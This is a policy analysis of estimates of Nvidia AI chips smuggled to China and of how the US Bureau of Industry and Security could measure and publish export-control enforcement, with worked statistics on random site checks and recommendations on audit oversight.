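Researchers outside government have made the best public estimates of chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a new one. The two later estimates are in H100 equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

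| Estimate | Published | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | probably April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e, or 466,000 chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

(Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025. That is probably a slip, because the estimate builds on CNAS's figure from June of that year.)

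Epoch AI combined two models of chip smuggling. The first starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. The second model multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass those sellers. Its median is 700,000.

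The first model depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That implies three undetected chips for every detected one, whereas 80 per cent, the top of Epoch AI's range, implies one undetected chip for every four detected.

Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 imported chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited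 told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. An independent count of Megaspeed's chips could resolve much of this uncertainty.

The three estimates are fairly close, but they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model of the grey market. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

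Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers in China have less reason to hide the servers, because selling the chips is legal there. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it, because customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each country treats goods in transit.

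Procurement records can show where chips end up. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes as one likely route for restricted Nvidia chips. Such records can give only a minimum count of the chips, because many buyers never publish their contracts.

Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is only about a sixth of that. This total is larger than Epoch AI's partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Both shares are large enough to matter for US policy.

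BIS and Nvidia do not appear to have published their own estimates. In March 2026 two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's earlier denials had misled officials deciding on licences for China (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). He first acknowledged the smuggling in his testimony on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips (CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). That could be true whichever estimate is right, since smugglers buy through companies that look legitimate.

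### Better measures

The five measures in the table would show more about AI chips than the totals BIS publishes now. Each has a weakness that an auditor should look for.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power with a confirmed location | Computing power that an inspector, approved auditor or signed location check confirmed in the past year, divided by the total exported and still in service | BIS accepts owners' statements as confirmation |
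| Sites visited | Known sites that BIS inspected in the past two years, divided by all known sites | Officers choose small, easy sites |
| Failure rate in random checks | Failed sites divided by all randomly chosen sites | BIS changes the definition of failure |
| Days from first signal to action | Time from a tip, alert or failed check to a decision | BIS leaves out cases that are still open |
| Missing chips recovered or explained | Chips that someone found or accounted for within 180 days, divided by all chips reported missing | BIS accepts weak explanations |

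BIS should weight the first measure by computing power, because newer chips are much more powerful. For example, if it has confirmed the location of 1,000 H200s but not of 1,000 B200s, it has located half of the chips but only about 30 per cent of the computing power.

BIS already has some of the data to measure delays. The auditors examined how quickly specialists added parties to the watch list after the 94 unverified checks relating to Russia and Belarus, a step that BIS said should take days. Specialists acted promptly in 26 cases and took more than a year in 23, and the longest delay was 706 days. In another 15 cases, they had not added the party. An average of the completed cases would leave out those 15, which are arguably the worst. BIS should therefore publish the median delay, the number of open cases and how long they have been open.

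### What six failures in 100 visits would mean

Suppose that inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen sites and 6 fail, meaning that chips are missing and the owner cannot account for them within 30 days. The best single estimate of the failure rate among all sites is 6 per cent. Another random 100 might have produced three failures or ten, so BIS should also give a range. A standard formula for this is the Wilson interval:

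(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.06, and n is the number of sites, 100. For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. The result is 2.8 to 12.5 per cent. If there were 400 sites in total, between about 11 and 50 of them would fail. (The range would be slightly narrower in practice, because the inspectors have already visited a quarter of the sites.)

Suppose that BIS also visits 100 sites that its analysts find suspicious, and 30 fail. Applying that rate to all 400 sites would give 120 failures, more than twice the top of the range from the random visits. The rate of almost 20 per cent that BIS cites for its Russia and Belarus checks should not be applied to all sites either. Comparing random and targeted visits is still useful. Here the suspicious sites fail five times as often as the random ones, so the analysts are choosing well.

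One year of random visits would rarely show whether diversion had fallen. If 3 of 100 sites failed the next year, the range would be 1.0 to 8.5 per cent, which overlaps heavily with the first year's. BIS would need to sample about 750 sites each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 3 per cent, and this example has fewer sites than that. BIS would do better to combine several years of results before claiming success.

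BIS should report refusals separately from failures. If six of 100 sampled sites fail a check and four others refuse entry, the failure rate in the sample could be anything from 6 to 10 per cent.

Over several years, Congress could compare the random failure rate with the penalties.

| Penalties | Random failure rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Enforcement is probably deterring diversion |
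| Rising | Steady or rising | BIS is busier, but diversion continues |
| Falling | Falling | There may be fewer violations to punish |
| Falling | Rising | Monitoring is probably failing |

BIS would look unsuccessful in the third case if Congress judged it by penalties alone.

### What BIS can publish safely

Publishing a worldwide figure would help smugglers much less than revealing which sites BIS visits and how it chooses them. If BIS announced that it had confirmed the location of 70 per cent of exported computing power, a smuggler would not know which sites were in the other 30 per cent.

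The inspector general's audit of checks in China shows one way to report how serious a failure was without revealing sensitive details. At BIS's request, the auditors redacted the kinds of goods in 23 checks that officers never made. The public version still gives the number of checks and the value of the goods in each category, $1.75 million in all.

For AI chips, BIS could publish all five measures once a year, by region rather than country, and combine regions that have few sites. It should also publish its definitions and sample sizes, but keep site names, risk scores and the dates of future visits secret. Congressional committees could receive the figures for each country in a confidential annex. BIS might withhold figures because they are embarrassing, so the inspector general should review anything it leaves out.

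### Who should check the figures

Congress could add these measures to the subjects that BIS's annual report must cover. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Senators could seek the first figures early by asking him how much of the exported computing power BIS can locate.

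GAO is well placed to review the design of the measures every few years because it can also examine the other departments involved. The inspector general could test the data each year by sampling "confirmed" sites and checking that the inspection notes, photographs and test results exist.

The inspector general's two audits of end-use checks in 2026 were thorough, but neither gives separate results for AI chips. Both were also slow to appear, the May audit 31 months after the end of the period it covered and the June audit 21 months after. The auditors are still considering how BIS selects checks on goods restricted for China, and plan a separate report if they find problems.

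Proposed budget cuts may make this work harder. The President's 2027 budget would nearly double BIS's funding but cut the inspector general's from $48 million to $38 million. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *FY 2027 Congressional Submission* shows that audit posts, which cover the whole department, would fall from 112 to 92, and puts the average salary and benefits of audit staff at about $243,000. Four auditors working only on BIS would therefore cost just under $1 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $450 million requested for the bureau.
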